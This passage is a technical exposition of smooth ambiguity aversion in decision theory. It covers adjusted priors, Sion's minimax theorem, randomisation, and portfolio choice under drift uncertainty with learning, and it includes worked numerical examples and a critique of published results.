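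*A Note on Comparative Ambiguity Aversion and Justifiability* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2016) studies a menu of the same shape, with profiles (0, 1), (1, 0) and a safe (1/3, 1/3). With φ(x) = x^(1/θ), the safe action is best for some prior exactly when θ is at least log₂ 3, or about 1.58. It is therefore best for some prior under the square root (θ = 2), but for no prior under ambiguity neutrality (θ = 1).

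They show that, in general, making φ more concave never removes an action from the set of actions that are best for at least one prior. The two bets stay in the set because someone who is nearly sure of a model will still bet on it, though she needs more confidence than she would if she were ambiguity neutral. When φ is the square root, she bets on a model only if she gives it a probability of at least 0.58, rather than 0.5.

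An ambiguity-averse person can therefore make any choice that a Bayesian can make, though perhaps with a different prior, as well as some choices that no Bayesian makes. In the limit of extreme aversion, where she follows Wald's rule, she can no longer make every Bayesian choice. Battigalli and colleagues show this by adding the profile (2/7, 6/7) to the menu. A Bayesian with an even prior picks it, since its expected utility is 4/7. Someone who uses Wald's rule never picks it, because the safe 1/3 beats its worst case of 2/7 if she considers both models possible, and a bet on the model pays 1 if she considers only that model possible.

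### What a convex menu changes

In the three-action example, she would prefer a mixture of nine parts C and one part A to C itself. The mixture has the profile (4.5, 3.7), which is worth 4.08 to her, but the menu doesn't contain it. The gap disappears if the menu is *convex*, meaning that it contains every mixture of any two of its profiles.

Suppose φ is concave and differentiable, with finite positive slopes at the profile X*. On a convex menu, X* maximises ∫ φ(X) dμ if and only if it maximises E_Q* X, where the adjusted prior Q* is proportional to φ′(X*)μ.

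Suppose X* is best for the smooth decision maker, and let Y be any other profile on the menu. For every t between 0 and 1, the menu also contains X* + t(Y − X*), so the average

∫ φ(X* + t(Y − X*)) dμ

cannot be higher than it is at t = 0. Its slope at t = 0 is therefore zero or negative:

∫ φ′(X*)(Y − X*) dμ ≤ 0

Dividing by ∫ φ′(X*) dμ gives E_Q* Y ≤ E_Q* X*, so a Bayesian with the prior Q* would also choose X*. Conversely, suppose X* has the highest expected utility under Q*. Then E_Q* Y ≤ E_Q* X* for every Y on the menu, so by the tangent inequality no Y is better than X* for the smooth decision maker.

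The proof of the converse does not use the convexity of the menu, so on any menu, an action that is best under its own adjusted prior is also best under the smooth rule. The last column of the table shows that the three-action menu contains no such action.

The interchange also follows. If the opponent commits to Q*, the decision maker can get at most R(Q*, E_Q* X*), which equals C(X*). The reversed problem therefore has a value of at most C(X*), and we already know its value cannot be lower. Game theorists call the pair (X*, Q*) a *saddle point*, because neither player can gain by changing only their own move.

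The menu need not be convex, as long as for any mixture of two profiles it contains a profile that is at least as good under every model. This is enough because adding inferior profiles does not affect her choice. An investor's menu usually has this property. If she splits her money between two portfolios, her wealth is the average of what the two would have given her, and when u is concave, the utility of an average is at least the average of the utilities.

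### Finding the prior before the action

The formula Q* ∝ φ′(X*)μ depends on the best action, so it cannot be used to find that action, but the reversed problem can. Suppose the decision maker divides €2 between two claims. Each euro in the claim on θ₁ pays €16 if θ₁ is the true model, and each euro in the claim on θ₂ pays €1 if θ₂ is true. With u(c) = √c, putting a euros into the claim on θ₁ gives the profile (√(16a), √(2 − a)). Let φ again be the logarithm and the prior even.

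For each prior Q = (q, 1 − q), we solve the Bayesian problem and multiply its value by the penalty factor for the logarithm, which is 1/(2√(q(1 − q))) here.

| Prior Q | Bayesian's choice of a | Profile | Expected utility | With penalty | Smooth value of the profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | €1.88 | (5.49, 0.34) | 2.92 | 2.92 | 1.37 |
| (0.3, 0.7) | €1.49 | (4.89, 0.71) | 1.96 | 2.14 | 1.87 |
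| (0.2, 0.8) | €1.00 | (4.00, 1.00) | 1.60 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | €0.33 | (2.30, 1.29) | 1.39 | 2.32 | 1.72 |

The penalised value is lowest at the prior (0.2, 0.8), where the Bayesian puts €1 into each claim and gets the profile of the urn bet. The last column also has its highest value in that row. Every prior gives an upper limit on what the smooth decision maker can achieve, and every action gives a lower limit. The two limits meet at 2 here, so putting €1 into each claim is best.

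She acts like a Bayesian with the prior (0.2, 0.8) only on this menu. Suppose a euro in the claim on θ₁ pays €4 instead of €16. The smooth decision maker still puts €1 into each claim, and her adjusted prior becomes (1/3, 2/3). A Bayesian with the prior (0.2, 0.8) would cut her stake in θ₁ to €0.40. Källblad notes that in investment problems generally, the equivalence holds only *a posteriori* because the least favourable prior is part of the solution.

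### Sion's theorem

The proof for convex menus relied on the slopes of φ, but a more general result does not need them. John von Neumann had shown that the order of moves does not matter in a game where each player chooses probabilities for a finite list of moves and the payoff is linear in each player's probabilities. Sion's *On General Minimax Theorems* (1958) greatly weakened the linearity requirement.

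One player chooses x to make f(x, y) large, and the other chooses y to make it small. Sion's conditions are as follows.

- The set of possible x and the set of possible y are both convex, and at least one of them is compact. (For a set of points on a line or in a plane, compact means closed and bounded.)
- For each y, f is quasiconcave in x, so a mixture of two choices is at least as good for the maximiser as the worse of the two. For each x, f is quasiconvex in y, which is the same condition from the minimiser's side.
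- f is upper semicontinuous in x and lower semicontinuous in y. This means that a player who moves ever closer to some choice cannot do better in the limit than by making that choice.

Then sup inf f = inf sup f. (The supremum and infimum replace the maximum and minimum because a player may be able to approach the best value without reaching it.)

In our problem, x is the action, y is the prior, and f is R(Q, E_Q X). On a convex menu, f is quasiconcave in the profile because expected utility is linear in the profile and R is non-decreasing in expected utility. The earlier argument about mixing price lists and budgets shows that f is quasiconvex in the prior. Sion's weak conditions matter here because R need not be concave in expected utility or convex in the prior.

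Sion gives an example to show that the semicontinuity condition is needed. Both players choose a number between 0 and 1. The payoff is 0 if x is below 1/2 and y = 0, or if x is at least 1/2 and y = 1. Otherwise it is 1. The minimiser can make the payoff 0 by choosing y after seeing x, but no single y does so against every x. The value is thus 0 when the maximiser moves first and 1 when the minimiser does. Only the semicontinuity condition fails, because at y = 1 the payoff is 1 for every x below 1/2 and drops to 0 at 1/2 itself.

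Compactness rules out another kind of failure. For example, if two players each name a number of any size and the higher number wins, whoever speaks last can always win.

### Conditions on priors and utilities

The set of all priors is compact when there are finitely many models, but it may not be when there are infinitely many, because a sequence of priors can put its weight on ever more extreme models. Borgonovo and colleagues avoid this by restricting the unknown expected return of a share to a compact set.

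Bäuerle and Mahayni face a further difficulty because their weights need not sum to one and can have an arbitrarily large total. They assume that the prior has compact support and consider only weights whose total stays below some large constant. Bounding the total doesn't change the minimum, because the minimum is attained at weights with a finite total. They then use a version of the minimax theorem, due to Hellmuth Kneser and Ky Fan and also in Sion's paper, that requires only the minimiser's set to be compact.

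Källblad works directly with probabilities over market outcomes and assumes that those with a bounded penalty form a relatively weakly compact set. Without this assumption and some continuity, Källblad can still prove that a best investment exists, but not that maximising over investments and minimising over priors can be interchanged. There may then be no single prior that reproduces the investor's behaviour.

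The continuity condition requires R to be continuous in expected utility. The general representation theorem guarantees only that R is continuous from the right, but the proof by Borgonovo and colleagues uses full continuity to show that the penalised value is lower semicontinuous in the prior. The exponential function's additive penalty satisfies the condition.

Power functions also need positive utilities, because their penalty multiplies expected utility by a factor of at least 1. Multiplying a negative expected utility by such a factor lowers it, so moving away from μ would help the opponent instead of penalising it. An investor with u(x) = −1/x has negative utility at every wealth level, so we cannot apply a power φ directly to her expected utility. Bäuerle and Mahayni handle such an investor by reversing the sign and minimising over strategies.

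Borgonovo and colleagues also require μ and Q to be *equivalent*, meaning they give zero probability to the same models. This holds for the adjusted prior whenever the slopes of φ are finite and positive. It can fail if φ(x) equals −(5 − x)² up to 5 and is flat above 5. For the profile (9, 1), the slope is zero under θ₁, so the adjusted prior is (0, 1). A Bayesian with that prior is indifferent between (9, 1) and (0, 1), although the smooth decision maker strictly prefers (9, 1).

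A Bayesian with an equivalent prior may have several best actions. Suppose the menu consists of all mixtures of A = (9, 1) and B = (1, 9), and φ is again the logarithm. The smooth decision maker chooses (5, 5), and her adjusted prior is even. Under that prior, every mixture has expected utility 5, so A is also optimal for the Bayesian, although it is worth only 3 to the smooth decision maker. Someone who finds the prior first must therefore pick, among the Bayesian's best actions, one whose own adjusted prior is Q*. If the Bayesian problem has a unique solution, as in the example with two claims, that solution also solves the smooth problem. In Källblad's setting, with strictly increasing R, the best payoff is unique wherever the least favourable probability is positive, and unique everywhere if that probability is equivalent to the reference probability.

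### Tossing a coin

The three-action menu becomes convex if the decision maker can randomise. A fair coin toss between A and B gives her an expected utility of 5 under both models, more than C gives under each. A Bayesian with an even prior would also be willing to choose the coin toss.

Battigalli and colleagues prove a general version of this, building on work by Wald and the game theorist David Pearce. Under mild conditions, an action is best for a Bayesian with some prior if and only if no randomisation over the menu has higher expected utility under every model. C fails this test because a coin toss between A and B beats it under both models, though neither A nor B alone does.

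The idea goes back to Wald (1947), who showed in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* that, under weak conditions, for any statistical procedure there is another that is optimal for some prior (or a limit of such procedures) and does at least as well whatever the truth is. Kuzmics (2017) concludes in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty* that, under ambiguity, a person who follows Wald's approach may have preferences that violate expected utility, but she always chooses as if she were maximising it, even when she uses the minmax rule.

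But does a coin toss really give her (5, 5)? It depends on when she averages over the coin. If she averages within each model and then applies φ, the value is

φ⁻¹( ∫ φ(½A + ½B) dμ ) = 5

If she evaluates each action with φ and then averages over the coin, the value is

φ⁻¹( ½ ∫ φ(A) dμ + ½ ∫ φ(B) dμ ) = 3

and she stays with C. Economists call the two treatments *ex post* and *ex ante* randomisation, since the coin comes after the uncertainty about the state resolves in one and before it in the other. Battigalli and colleagues use the ex ante version as a device in their proof, and they assume that the menu already contains every randomisation that is feasible.

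Howard Raiffa used the ex post reading in 1961 to criticise Ellsberg. Someone who faces the unknown urn can toss a coin to decide which colour to bet on, which gives her a one-half chance of winning whatever the urn contains. *Ambiguous Contracts* (2023) models an employer who can exploit a worker's ambiguity aversion by leaving the payment rule uncertain, but only if the worker cannot randomise over actions. The paper also cites later work that disputes whether a mental coin toss removes ambiguity at all.

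*Randomization and ambiguity perception* (Akita and Nakamura, 2025) describes a person who may like a coin toss between two ambiguous bets less than either bet alone. One bet is that the temperature in Athens is at least 20°C, the other is the same bet about Beijing, and she knows little about either city. If she tosses the coin, she still ends up with one of the two bets, but she has to think about both cities.

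In the three-action example, the coin toss helps the decision maker only if she can commit to its result. If the coin selects A, she has a profile worth 3 and will want to switch to C, which is worth 4.

### Convexity from many states

An investor can sometimes use a market instead of a coin. Suppose she can buy payoffs that depend on the final price of a share, and no single price has positive probability under any model. She can then take A's payoffs at some prices and B's at the others. With finitely many models, a theorem of Aleksei Lyapunov guarantees that she can divide the prices so that, under every model, the expected utility of the combined payoff is the average of A's and B's. This gives (5, 5), and there is no toss for her to regret because the randomness is part of the payoff she bought.

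Whether a decision maker appears Bayesian can also depend on how the market operates. In a 1992 paper, James Dow and Sérgio da Costa Werlang showed that an investor with a fixed set of priors may refuse to trade over a range of prices. Their investor knows the price when she trades. In *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, Greinecker and Kuzmics (2020) instead have her place limit orders, which commit her to trade if the price reaches a chosen level. They find that an observer cannot then distinguish her behaviour from that of an expected utility maximiser.

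Randomisation also helps with decisions about when to stop. A company choosing when to close a plant cannot mix an early closure with a late one, since closing at a date halfway between them is a different action and may be worse than both. Mazzon and Tankov (2024), in *Optimal stopping and divestment timing under scenario ambiguity and learning*, therefore allow *randomised stopping times* in their proof, under which the company stops at each date with some probability. These rules form a convex set, so the minimax theorem applies. *Optimal stopping under model uncertainty* (2014) uses the same device for a related problem and gives conditions under which ordinary stopping rules achieve the same value as randomised ones. Intuitively, past price movements can supply the randomness instead.

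### Ambiguity lovers

When φ is convex, the value of an action is a maximum over priors, so choosing the best action means maximizing over both actions and priors. The order of two maxima never matters, so they can be interchanged on every menu, without convexity, compactness or randomization. Bäuerle and Mahayni use this for investors who are less averse to ambiguity than to risk.

The tangent argument shows the same thing. For a convex φ, the inequality reverses to

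∫ φ(Y) dμ ≥ ∫ φ(X*) dμ + ∫ φ′(X*)(Y − X*) dμ

If X* is best on the menu, the left side is no larger than the first term on the right, so the last integral is at most zero and X* has the highest expected utility under Q*. With φ(x) = x² and the three-action menu, A and B are each worth 6.40 and C is worth 4. If she chooses A, her adjusted prior is the optimistic (0.9, 0.1), under which A has an expected utility of 8.2 and B has 1.8.

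For an ambiguity lover, however, an action can be best under its own adjusted prior without being best overall. Suppose the menu contains only A = (9, 1) and (1, 8). The adjusted prior for (1, 8) is (1/9, 8/9), under which it has expected utility 7.2 against 1.9 for A. But she values A at 6.40 and (1, 8) at only 5.70. Each action is best under its own optimistic prior, so she has to compare the penalised values under both priors to choose.

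## How does the adjusted prior solve an investment problem with learning?

The example with two claims took two steps, solving a Bayesian problem for each prior and then comparing the penalised values. Bäuerle and Mahayni use the same steps for an investor who trades continuously and learns about the unknown average growth rate of share prices from the prices themselves. The usual method for such problems, which finds the best plan by working backwards from the final date, fails here because the investor applies φ to an expected utility, so her objective is not itself an expectation.

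### The market

The setting is the Black–Scholes market, the standard model of share prices in continuous time. A bond has a constant price, so the interest rate is zero, and a stock has a price S that follows

dS/S = m dt + σ dB

where B is a Brownian motion (a random walk with infinitely small steps), m is the *drift* and σ is the volatility. The investor knows σ but not m, which is constant. This is a natural division, since frequent price data give a good estimate of volatility but help very little with drift. Ten years of prices for a stock with 15% volatility pin down its drift only to within a standard error of 15%/√10, or 4.7 percentage points, however often she looks.

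Let θ = m/σ, the *market price of risk*. Each possible θ is a model, and the prior μ gives it a probability. (With several stocks θ is a vector, and the theory goes through.) Prices reveal the sum Y(t) = B(t) + θt, but not how much of it is luck and how much is drift. The likelihood of a signal y at date t, compared with a stock that has no drift, is

L(θ) = exp(θy − ½θ²t)

The investor updates her beliefs by multiplying the prior probability of each θ by L(θ) and dividing by the average likelihood, F(t, y) = ∫ L(θ) dμ. F appears in all the formulas below.

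The investor's utility from final wealth W is u(W) = W^α/α, where α is below 1 and not zero. Her relative risk aversion is 1 − α, and logarithmic utility corresponds to the limit as α goes to zero.

### The Bayesian solution

An ambiguity-neutral investor maximises ∫ E_θ[u(W)] dμ. Bäuerle and Mahayni take the solution from earlier work, and a short argument gives it. By trading continuously she can obtain any final wealth that depends on the price path, provided she can pay for it. The cost of a payoff W is E₀[W], the expectation it would have if the stock had no drift. Her own expected utility is E₀[F u(W)], where F is the average likelihood at the final date T. Maximising this with initial wealth x₀ gives

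W = x₀ F^γ / E₀[F^γ], with γ = 1/(1 − α)

and the highest expected utility is

V = (x₀^α/α) × (E₀[F^γ])^(1/γ)

The fraction of wealth that she initially holds in the stock is

(γ/σ) × E₀[F′ F^(γ−1)] / E₀[F^γ]

where F′ is the slope of F in y. At later dates the same formula applies with her updated beliefs and the remaining time.

If she knew θ, the fraction would be γθ/σ at every date, which economists call the Merton fraction. When she doesn't know θ, her initial fraction is a weighted average of the Merton fractions for the possible values of θ. The weight on each value is proportional to μ(θ)X(θ), where X is the utility profile of her best strategy.

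Bäuerle and Grether (2017), in *Extremal Behavior of Long-Term Investors with Power Utility*, split the fraction into the Merton fraction, with the unknown drift replaced by its current estimate, and a *hedging demand*, which exists because today's returns also give information about future returns. If α is positive, an extra euro is worth more to the investor when prospects are good, so she holds more stock than the estimate alone would justify. If α is negative, she holds less. *Portfolio choice, portfolio liquidation, and portfolio transition under drift uncertainty* (2016) describes the investor with negative α as starting with a small position and adjusting it after watching the stock.

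An investor with logarithmic utility has no hedging demand and uses her current estimate. For the other investors, hedging demand disappears as the final date approaches, as *Learning and Portfolio Decisions for HARA Investors* (2015) shows for power, logarithmic and exponential utility.

### Six combinations of signs

The ambiguity-averse investor has a second power function, v(x) = x^λ/λ, for uncertainty about θ. She maximises the nested certainty equivalent, which for these functions is

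( ∫ (E_θ[W^α])^(λ/α) dμ )^(1/λ)

The ambiguity function φ = v∘u⁻¹ is therefore a power of expected utility with exponent λ/α. The investor is ambiguity averse if λ is below α, neutral if they are equal, and ambiguity loving if λ is above α.

Bäuerle and Mahayni use the unnormalised weights from the reverse Hölder inequality to remove the outer power, and they need a separate version for each combination of signs. In the table, "min" and "max" mean minimising and maximising ∫ E_θ[W^α] dQ over the permitted weights Q.

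| α | λ | Attitude to ambiguity | Strategy | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | above α | loving | max | max |
| positive | between 0 and α | averse | max | min |
| positive | negative | averse | max | min |
| negative | positive | loving | min | min |
| negative | between α and 0 | loving | min | min |
| negative | below α | averse | min | max |

When α is negative, utility is negative, so she minimises E_θ[W^α] and adverse weights make it large. In the three averse rows, the strategy and the weights are therefore chosen to move this expectation in opposite directions, and the problem is a worst case over weights. In the three loving rows, both are chosen to move it in the same direction, so there is no worst case, as with any convex φ.

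The permitted weights satisfy a bound on

( ∫ (dQ/dμ)^r dμ )^(1/r), with r = λ/(λ − α)

This quantity must be at most 1 if λ/α is above 1, and at least 1 otherwise. In all six cases, one can fix the weights, rescale them into a prior, and use the Bayesian solution. Ambiguity affects only the remaining search over weights.

### Two possible drifts and ten years

Bäuerle and Mahayni's numerical work uses a market whose drift is either 9% or 3%, with equal prior probability. Volatility is 15%, the horizon is ten years and the investor starts with €1. The market price of risk is 0.6 under the good drift, θ₁, and 0.2 under the bad one, θ₂.

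Let α = 0.5 and λ = 0.25. Then λ/α = ½, so the ambiguity function is again proportional to the square root. Also, γ = 2, so the Bayesian problem requires computing only the expectation of a square. An investor this tolerant of risk borrows heavily. Her Merton fractions are 8 for the good drift and 2.67 for the bad one, so she would hold €8 or €2.67 of stock for each euro of wealth.

For weights q₁ and q₂ the average likelihood is q₁L(θ₁) + q₂L(θ₂). Since E₀[L(θᵢ)L(θⱼ)] = exp(θᵢθⱼT), the expectation of its square is

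q₁² e^3.6 + q₂² e^0.4 + 2q₁q₂ e^1.2

Here r = −1, so the constraint on the weights is 1/q₁ + 1/q₂ ≤ 4. It binds at the minimum, where q₁ = 0.349 and q₂ = 0.880. These weights sum to 1.229, so the adjusted prior gives the good drift a probability of 0.349/1.229 = 0.284.

The minimum is 7.66. With these parameters, it is also the nested certainty equivalent in euros, so the investor values her opportunity as highly as a sure €7.66 in ten years. An ambiguity-neutral investor with the same α would value the same opportunity at €11.18.

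Borgonovo and colleagues use probabilities that sum to one and a penalty factor instead of unnormalised weights, which makes the search easier to follow. For the square root and an even prior, the factor is 1/(4q(1 − q)), where q is the probability of the good drift.

| Probability of the good drift | Bayesian's initial stock fraction | Expected utility | With penalty | Smooth value of the strategy |
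|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.43 | 6.69 | 6.69 | 5.42 |
| 0.4 | 7.11 | 5.65 | 5.89 | 5.49 |
| 0.3 | 6.59 | 4.66 | 5.54 | 5.53 |
| 0.284 | 6.48 | 4.50 | 5.53 | 5.53 |
| 0.2 | 5.72 | 3.73 | 5.83 | 5.48 |

As in the example with two claims, the penalised value reaches its minimum where the smooth value reaches its maximum. Ambiguity aversion lowers the investor's initial stock fraction from 7.43 to 6.48.

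The adjusted prior should also satisfy the tangent formula, Q* ∝ φ′(X)μ, which here means Q* ∝ X^(−1/2)μ. The Bayesian with prior (0.284, 0.716) has expected utilities proportional to

0.284 × e^3.6 + 0.716 × e^1.2 = 12.77 under θ₁

0.284 × e^1.2 + 0.716 × e^0.4 = 2.01 under θ₂

The inverse square roots of 12.77 and 2.01 are 0.280 and 0.705. Rescaled to sum to one, they are 0.284 and 0.716, so the calculation returns the same prior.

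Her strategy has an expected utility of 11.35 under the good drift, 5% less than the ambiguity-neutral strategy's 11.94, and 1.79 under the bad drift, 24% more than the neutral strategy's 1.44. If she used the neutral strategy, her certainty equivalent would be €7.33, about 4% lower. Ignoring the large change in the prior, from 0.5 to 0.284, therefore costs this investor little.

### Learning from the adjusted prior

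The investor treats Q* as an ordinary prior and updates it by Bayes' rule. She learns slowly. Suppose that after five years the stock has risen by 48%, which is what a 9% drift produces when the random shocks sum to zero. The likelihood ratio in favour of the good drift is e^0.4, or about 1.5. Her probability of the good drift rises from 0.284 to 0.372, while a Bayesian's rises from 0.5 to 0.599.

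Her stock fraction nevertheless falls, from 6.48 to 5.77. The part that depends on her current estimate rises from 4.18 to 4.65, but the hedging demand falls from 2.30 to 1.12 because she has less time left to use what she learns.

This plan is best as judged at the start, but if she applied the smooth rule again after five years, she might want a different one. *Time-consistency of optimal investment under smooth ambiguity* (Balter, Mahayni and Schweizer, 2021) shows that this conflict arises when the prior over drifts is normal. In *Equilibrium Portfolio Selection for Smooth Ambiguity Preferences*, Guan, Liang and Xia (2023) therefore look for a strategy that the investor would not want to abandon later, instead of the one that is best today.

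Bäuerle and Mahayni also measure the value of learning by comparing their investor with one who must fix her stock fraction in advance as a function of time alone. They find that the difference is small, even at long horizons. In the example, the best such plan holds 6.55 times wealth in the stock throughout and has a certainty equivalent of €7.25, compared with €7.66 with learning. For the ambiguity-neutral investor, the figures are €11.02 and €11.18. They explain that there is little to learn over a short period, while over a very long one both investors start by investing according to the same extreme drift.

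### More ambiguity aversion

With α fixed at 0.5 and a ten-year horizon, lower values of λ change the adjusted prior and the stock fraction as follows.

| λ | Attitude | Adjusted probability of the good drift | Initial stock fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | loving | 0.759 | 7.83 |
| 0.5 | neutral | 0.500 | 7.43 |
| 0.25 | averse | 0.284 | 6.48 |
| 0 (logarithm) | averse | 0.168 | 5.33 |
| −0.5 | averse | 0.074 | 3.84 |

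The fraction 5.33 in the fourth row is the plain average of the two Merton fractions. Combining the Bayesian weights μ(θ)X(θ) with the adjusted prior explains this. Since Q* is proportional to X^(λ/α − 1)μ, the smooth investor's weights on the Merton fractions are proportional to

μ(θ) X(θ)^(λ/α)

The exponent is zero when v is the logarithm, so she weights the Merton fractions by her original prior. Her ambiguity aversion exactly cancels the optimism from her risk tolerance.

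### Longer horizons

The adjustment also grows with the horizon. Over a few months, the investor's expected utility is nearly the same under either drift, so φ has nearly the same slope at both, and Q* stays close to μ. As T goes to zero, she holds the average of the Merton fractions under the original prior, whatever her attitude to ambiguity. Over decades, the drifts lead to very different levels of wealth, so the slopes differ greatly and Q* moves further from μ.

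The table shows the initial stock fraction for α = 0.5, with the adjusted probability of the good drift in brackets.

| Horizon | Neutral (λ = 0.5) | Averse (λ = 0.25) | Averse (λ = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.55 (0.500) | 5.44 (0.480) | 5.13 (0.424) |
| 10 years | 7.43 (0.500) | 6.48 (0.284) | 3.84 (0.074) |
| 20 years | 7.95 (0.500) | 7.35 (0.121) | 3.14 (0.009) |
| 30 years | 8.00 (0.500) | 7.76 (0.044) | 2.85 (0.001) |

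In the middle column, the prior becomes steadily more pessimistic while the stock fraction rises. The gap between this investor and the neutral one is widest at intermediate horizons. It is 0.11 at one year, 0.94 at ten and 0.23 at thirty.

The neutral column illustrates a theorem that Bäuerle and Grether proved for one stock and Bäuerle and Mahayni extended to several. As the horizon grows, a Bayesian who is less risk averse than a log investor (α > 0) starts out as if she knew that the drift was the best possible one, and one who is more risk averse (α < 0) starts out as if she knew it was the worst. This holds for any prior that gives every drift some probability. If the investor in the example gives the 9% drift only a 1% chance, she starts with a stock fraction of 2.79 for a ten-year horizon and 7.99 for a fifty-year horizon.

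This happens because expected utility compounds. If the investor knew θ, E₀[F^γ] would be exp(½γ(γ − 1)θ²T). When α is positive, γ is above 1 and this grows fastest for the largest θ, so over a long horizon the best model accounts for nearly all of her expected utility, however unlikely it was. When α is negative, γ is below 1 and the expression shrinks towards zero, most slowly for the smallest θ, so the worst model accounts for nearly all of it. This is not a result of learning, since it already determines what she does on the first day.

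Bäuerle and Mahayni prove that, with several stocks, drifts are better for the investor when the vector θ of market prices of risk is longer. For two uncorrelated stocks, θ = (0.5, 0.1) is better than θ = (0.35, 0.35) because the lengths are 0.51 and 0.49. The signs don't matter because the investor can sell short, so a stock that reliably falls is as useful to her as one that reliably rises.

A long horizon can also make the problem ill-defined. A normal prior puts no upper limit on the drift, and for investors less risk averse than a log investor, the formula in *Portfolio choice, portfolio liquidation, and portfolio transition under drift uncertainty* holds only up to a certain horizon. If the drift has a prior standard deviation of 3 percentage points, as in the two-drift example, and volatility is 15%, that horizon is 25 years for α = 0.5. Beyond it, the investor's expected utility is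 infinite.

### Does the long-horizon result hold under ambiguity?

Bäuerle and Mahayni conclude that the result carries over to ambiguity-averse investors. They argue that such an investor behaves like a Bayesian with an adjusted prior, and that the prior stops mattering at long horizons, so in the end "only the risk aversion of the investor matters". But the theorem assumes a fixed prior as T grows, and the adjusted prior changes with T. In the last column of the table, the probability of the good drift falls so fast that the investor approaches the worst Merton fraction, 2.67, although α is positive.

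In general, the adjusted prior gives each drift θ a weight proportional to μ(θ)X(θ)^(λ/α). In the example, the good drift shifts the distribution of the signal Y(T) up by 0.4T and leaves it otherwise unchanged. The logarithm of F rises by at least 0.2 for each unit of Y. Final wealth is proportional to F², and utility to the square root of wealth, so expected utility is higher under the good drift by a factor of at least e^(0.08T), whatever prior she uses. The ratio X(θ₁)/X(θ₂) therefore grows without limit as T increases, and all the weight ends up on the good drift if λ is positive or on the bad drift if λ is negative.

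The same argument works for any α when there is one stock and every possible drift is above the interest rate. The weight on each model is μ(θ) times the λ-th power of the strategy's certainty equivalent under that model. So at long horizons the sign of λ determines which drift the smooth investor follows, and α determines only how much she invests given that drift. For the Bayesian investor λ equals α, which gives Bäuerle and Grether's theorem for this case.

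Bäuerle and Mahayni's conclusion is therefore right when α and λ have the same sign. This includes the usual assumption in applied work, that investors are ambiguity averse and have a relative risk aversion above 1. The conclusion fails for an investor who is less risk averse than a log investor but has a negative λ, and for an ambiguity lover with a negative α and a positive λ.

### What the method leaves open

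Bäuerle and MacKay (2026), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Ambiguous Financial Markets with Learning*, credit the 2024 paper as the first to solve a smooth ambiguity investment problem in this market with learning, but they note that its method does not work for their objective. Their investor likes a high mean and dislikes variance, and she dislikes variance from differences between the models more than variance within each model. This objective lacks the linearity that the power functions allow. They instead write the variance as an optimisation problem, and when there are finitely many possible drifts, they can find the solution from a linear equation. In their numerical results too, ambiguity-averse investors generally hold less of the risky assets.

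Neither result shows whether the pessimistic prior would help a real investor. Bäuerle and Mahayni run the Bayesian strategy on historical S&P 500 returns. Their investor has a relative risk aversion of 6, a horizon of 14 years and a prior that gives equal weight to drifts of 9% and 3%, and she estimates volatility from the previous 250 or 50 trading days. They plot her stock fraction next to those of two investors who are each certain of one of the drifts, and then vary the drifts and the prior. They do not measure whose wealth grew more, and they leave an out-of-sample comparison with other strategies to future research.

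Such a comparison would be hard to interpret. At 15% volatility, a 14-year record estimates the drift with a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and the record contains only one draw of the drift. An optimistic strategy would look good if that draw was high, and a pessimistic one if it was low. A fair test would need many markets or many periods, but the assumption of a constant drift becomes doubtful over long periods.

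## Does the method work beyond concave investment problems?

The investors so far had utility that was concave in wealth, so their menus satisfied the convexity condition for swapping the order of choice. Borgonovo and colleagues drop the concavity assumption and apply the worst-case form to a fund manager whose pay includes an option, which gives her a reason to gamble.

### A manager with an option

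The fund starts with 10 units of money and runs for ten years. At the end, the manager receives a fixed 0.02 plus 20% of whatever the fund has above 1. With a relative risk aversion of 0.5, her utility from final fund wealth W is

U(W) = 2√(0.2 × max(W − 1, 0) + 0.02)

U is flat at 0.283 until the fund reaches 1, then rises steeply at first and more gradually after that. The corner at 1 makes it non-concave.

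The interest rate is 2% and the stock's volatility is 30%. Its drift is 9% with prior probability 0.8 and 3% with probability 0.2, and the manager learns about it from prices. Carpenter studied the same kind of contract in 2000 for a manager who knows the drift.

The method has five steps.

1. Rewrite the smooth objective as a worst case over priors, with the penalty function R.
2. Swap the order of choice, so that the prior comes first.
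3. Choose an ambiguity function for which R is linear in expected utility.
4. For each prior, solve the manager's Bayesian problem.
5. Search for the prior with the lowest penalised value.

The corner in U causes difficulties in steps 2 and 4.

### The concave envelope

The *concave envelope* of U is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below it. Here it is a straight line from W = 0 to W = 2.63 and equals U from there on. If the fund ends with 1.32 for sure, the manager's utility is 0.58. If it ends with 0 or 2.63 with equal probability, her expected utility is 0.73, which is the height of the line at 1.32. A manager who trades continuously can create such gambles, because she can make the fund's final wealth depend on the share price in any way she can afford. Her highest expected utility is therefore the same with U as with the envelope.

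Let ξ be the price today of one unit of wealth in a given market outcome, divided by the probability of that outcome. Borgonovo and colleagues attach a multiplier κ to the fund's budget and maximise U(W) − κξW separately for each outcome. With these parameters the solution is

W = 0.2/(κξ)² + 0.9 if κξ is below 0.34, and W = 0 otherwise

so the fund never ends with an amount between 0 and 2.63. An outcome where wealth is expensive gets nothing, since a little wealth there would not bring the option into the money. An ambiguity-neutral manager ends with an empty fund about 4% of the time if the drift is 9% and about 13% of the time if it is 3%.

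This part of the argument holds for any U because it bounds the objective one outcome at a time and never mixes two strategies.

### Does the order of choice still not matter?

For step 2, Borgonovo and colleagues apply Sion's minimax theorem, which requires the objective to be quasiconcave in the strategy. They argue that it is quasiconcave because wealth is linear in the strategy, U is increasing, and R never falls when expected utility rises.

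That reasoning works for a single market outcome, but it fails once the manager averages over outcomes. Suppose one strategy ends with 2 if the market rises and 0 if it falls, another does the opposite, and both outcomes are equally likely. Each strategy has an expected utility of 0.61. Combining half of each strategy gives 1 for sure, which has a utility of only 0.28.

The conditions they use in the proof are not sufficient, as the three-action menu from the minimax discussion shows. Suppose a manager divides €2 between a claim that pays €1 per euro if θ₁ is true and one that pays €1 per euro if θ₂ is true. Let U(x) = (1 + x)² for wealth up to €2, with slower growth above that. If she puts a euros into the claim on θ₁, her profile is

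((1 + a)², (3 − a)²)

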